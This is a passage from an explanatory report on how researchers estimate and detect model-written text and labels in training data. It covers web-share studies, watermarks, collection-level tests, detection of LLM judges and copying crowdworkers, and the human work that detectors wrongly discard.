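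This correction probably explains only a small part of the difference from Pew's 10%. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human pages in Pew's oldest snapshots and caught 72% of model-written ones on one English benchmark. If those rates hold, a flag rate of 10% means a true share of about 13%. The two teams also chose the detector's cut-off differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, the share of English web pages with model-written text could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

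The studies agree more on which domains contain the most model-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimated its share at 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov, and Pew found the same ranking. Developers can therefore reduce the share in their data by choosing their sources, but they can't eliminate it. These figures don't measure how much human signal is missing, because a page counts as model-written whether a model invented all of it or only edited a person's draft.

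### Traces in text

Open Pangram is a classifier trained on texts labelled as human or model-written. Binoculars, the second detector in the web study, needs no such training and flags text that a pair of language models can predict unusually well. On RAID, a benchmark made mostly with models from around 2023, each detector caught a little over 72% of model-written English. On texts that people had written together with newer models, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. In other languages, Open Pangram caught 36% of model-written text and Binoculars 15%.

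A watermark makes detection easier by adding a hidden pattern as the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a method in which a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the software makes the model more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 100 tokens of human text will contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Human text would almost never contain 80 by chance, since that is six standard deviations higher. The paper reports that 25 tokens can be enough for detection.

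The pattern can also survive training. Sander and Fernandez (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested models trained partly on watermarked text. When a model's weights were public, they could detect the watermark's influence even if only 5% of the training text carried it (p < 0.00001). The company that owns the watermark could therefore detect training on its model's output without seeing the training data. But *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can lose a learned watermark when fine-tuned on ordinary text, so a negative test doesn't show that people wrote the training data. A watermark helps a developer with an undocumented dataset only if the generating model used one and the developer can check for it.

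Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test for whole collections of text that needs no watermark. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how rare the rarer phrases are, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict the text. The score is the distance between these three measurements, f, and their averages in clean human text, μ:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

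Here Σ describes how the measurements vary, separately and together, in clean text, so a deviation counts for more in a measurement that varies little in human writing.

The researchers tested the score on four generators, excluding each generator's model family from the scoring models. The chance that a model-written document scored higher than a human one ranged from 82% to 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, each test used only 12 human and 12 generated documents, no generator had more than 135 million parameters, and repeated runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers have not yet compared the method with existing detectors.

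Accuracy also depends on how the developer sets the threshold for flagging a text. With a simple method and a target of 5% false alarms, the test wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. Setting the threshold with a separate set of 100 clean documents cut this to about 4%. The researchers built these documents from templates, so results might differ for real contracts and medical notes.

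Filtering can also delete the information a developer most wants to keep. In a very small experiment, Myakala and colleagues put eight invented facts into a collection that was mostly synthetic, then removed the highest-scoring parts. Removing up to 60% did no harm, but removing 75% deleted two or three of the facts, and the trained model could no longer recall them. A correction such as "14 days" may appear only once in a dataset, so a filter that removes too much could easily delete it.

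### Traces in labels

A model can watermark its text by favouring words from a random "green" half of its vocabulary, because it can often choose between several words without changing the meaning. This doesn't work for a label, since changing A to B reverses the judgement. Even if a label could be watermarked, a single token wouldn't be enough to show that a model produced it, because half of all human labels would be green by chance.

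In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns across labels. Their detector uses the answers and their scores, but no written explanations. It measures features that LLM judges tend to favour, such as length, complex sentences and a polished style, and learns how human and model scores relate to them. A group of scores is more likely to come from a model if longer answers get higher scores more consistently than they usually do from people.

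The researchers measured success with the F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. It depended heavily on how much information the labels contained:

| Change in the data | Dataset | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one judgement to 16 by the same judge | HelpSteer3 | 63.9 | 85.0 |
| From graded preferences to only better or worse | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| From five scores per paper to one | NeurIPS reviews | 97.2 | 72.3 |
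| From one model judge to a mixture of several | HelpSteer2 | 99.8 | 66.9 |

If half the judgements came from models, a detector that flagged everything would score 67, so the scores of 63.9 and 57.7 are of little practical use. Developers who reduce graded preferences to better or worse before training may also remove most of the evidence of who made the choice. Detection will probably become harder as model judges improve, because models that rank higher with human users were harder to tell from people.

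Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score workers rather than labels. Simply counting how often workers agree would reward those who use the same chatbot. The researchers therefore have a model label the questions too, and measure the agreement between workers that the model's answers don't explain:

1. They take all the questions to which the model gave the same answer, such as A.
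2. They measure how often a worker and a colleague give the same label to the same question.
3. They subtract how often the worker's label for one question matches the colleague's label for a different question.
4. They do the same for the model's other answers and take a weighted average.

For example, among the questions where the model chose A, most people might prefer A on 70% and B on the other 30%. If each honest worker gives the popular answer 90% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of questions. Their labels for two different questions match 55% of the time, so each worker scores 27 points. A worker who copies the model always answers A. This matches an honest worker's label 66% of the time, whether the labels are for the same question or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers paired together also score zero, because their labels always match in both comparisons.

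Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference questions, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On average, an original worker had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a cheater, compared with 65% to 70% under four other methods. For labels of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the chance was 85% to 94%.

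These results depend on the developer comparing workers' labels with those of the chatbot the workers copied. If the developer uses a different chatbot, some of the agreement caused by copying can be mistaken for human judgement. The method targets workers who copy or guess without thinking. Its guarantee for more complicated strategies, such as forming an opinion and then combining it with a chatbot's answer, requires conditions that did not hold in the researchers' tests.

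Both approaches also need a record of which labels came from the same person or judge. If an export to DPO format has removed the annotators' identities, a developer can't group the labels this way.

### How many human labels would a detector discard?

Even an accurate detector can remove a lot of human work when model-made labels are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 labels are model-made, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones, it flags 90 model labels and 45 human labels. A third of what the developer discards is then human, and ten model labels remain. The proportion changes with the number of model-made labels:

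| Model-made labels in 1,000 | Model labels flagged | Human labels flagged | Human share of the flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 8% |

Real detectors often have higher error rates than this. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 1% of benchmark texts, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. If the detector catches 72% of model-written text on both kinds of page, the researchers' estimates for August 2026 imply that people wrote about 11% of the flagged English-only pages and 61% of the flagged bilingual ones.

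The false alarms are the clearest sign in these studies of whose work a detector might wrongly remove, but they don't prove that bilingual writers are at greater risk. They clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

When labels are checked, people with unusual tastes may be mistaken for cheaters. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some original workers scored below the average cheater. The researchers suggest that these workers may have had difficult questions or may already have been cheating. Another possible reason is that the scoring method penalizes unusual preferences. In the example above, a worwho honestly prefers the unpopular answer 90% of the time would score −27, well below someone who copies the model. This is only a calculation, but it shows how removing low-scoring workers could erase a real minority preference.

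False accusations can also harm people. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when the researchers wrote their paper.

### Does the source show whether an example is useful?

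Even if a detector identified the source of every example correctly, a developer would still not know which examples to keep. In the refund dataset, a model's rewrite that keeps "14 days" is harmless, but a reviewer's typo that changes it to "41 days" is not. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, studied source and fitness separately, using texts about financial risk.

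The first experiment tested whether a classifier could identify which of seven models had written a text. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original texts, but only 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them and 29.0% after a model had changed their style. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. When Armstrong allowed a similar classifier to give no answer when its confidence was low, it still gave a single wrong source for 41% of the texts with a changed style. A pipeline that rewrites answers in a friendlier tone could therefore unintentionally hide which model wrote the earlier version.

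A classifier could still tell generated text from human text with almost perfect accuracy after the text was rewritten. However, the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the classifier may have been recognising the type of document.

In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 160 texts in each of three rounds and then trained on half of them. One rule kept the texts that a source classifier was least able to link to a particular known source. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a separate model, and a third kept texts at random. The trained models became worse at predicting human text under all three rules. Their perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round under the source rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule and 7.39 under random selection.

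The difference between the two rules could easily be chance (p = 0.746), but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points per round or more, so it does not show that the rules work equally well. The model being trained wrote all the candidate texts, so the experiment did not test whether removing model-written text from a mixture with human text helps. Armstrong's distinction between source and usefulness is sound, but this experiment gives no reason to stop keeping human data.

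*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) describes examples by how a model learns them, regardless of who wrote them. The method tracks the probability that the model gives to an example's label during training, then calculates the average and how much the probability varies. A low average with little variation marks an example as hard to learn. This could help developers find examples to review, but an unusual correct answer and an ordinary mistake may both be hard to learn, so someone would still have to check the answer, for example against a refund policy.

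Detection is more useful for estimating how much of a dataset came from models. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct its total in the same way as a judge's. In the example with 1,000 labels, the detector flags 13.5%, so the estimate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is the correct 10% even though a third of the flags are wrong. But if the false-alarm rate is really 8%, the detector will flag 16.2% of the labels, and a developer who assumes 5% will estimate 13%. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate on labels that people gave under supervision, much as Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022.

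Flags can also show which suppliers or batches to investigate first. The developer can then ask supervised annotators to label a sample again, without seeing the old labels. Armstrong sees a similar role for provenance in audits and in enforcing rules about which data a company may use. In the dataset, a flagged label's origin should stay "unknown". The detector's result and version should go in a separate field, so that a developer can reconsider the label if the detector turns out to be wrong.
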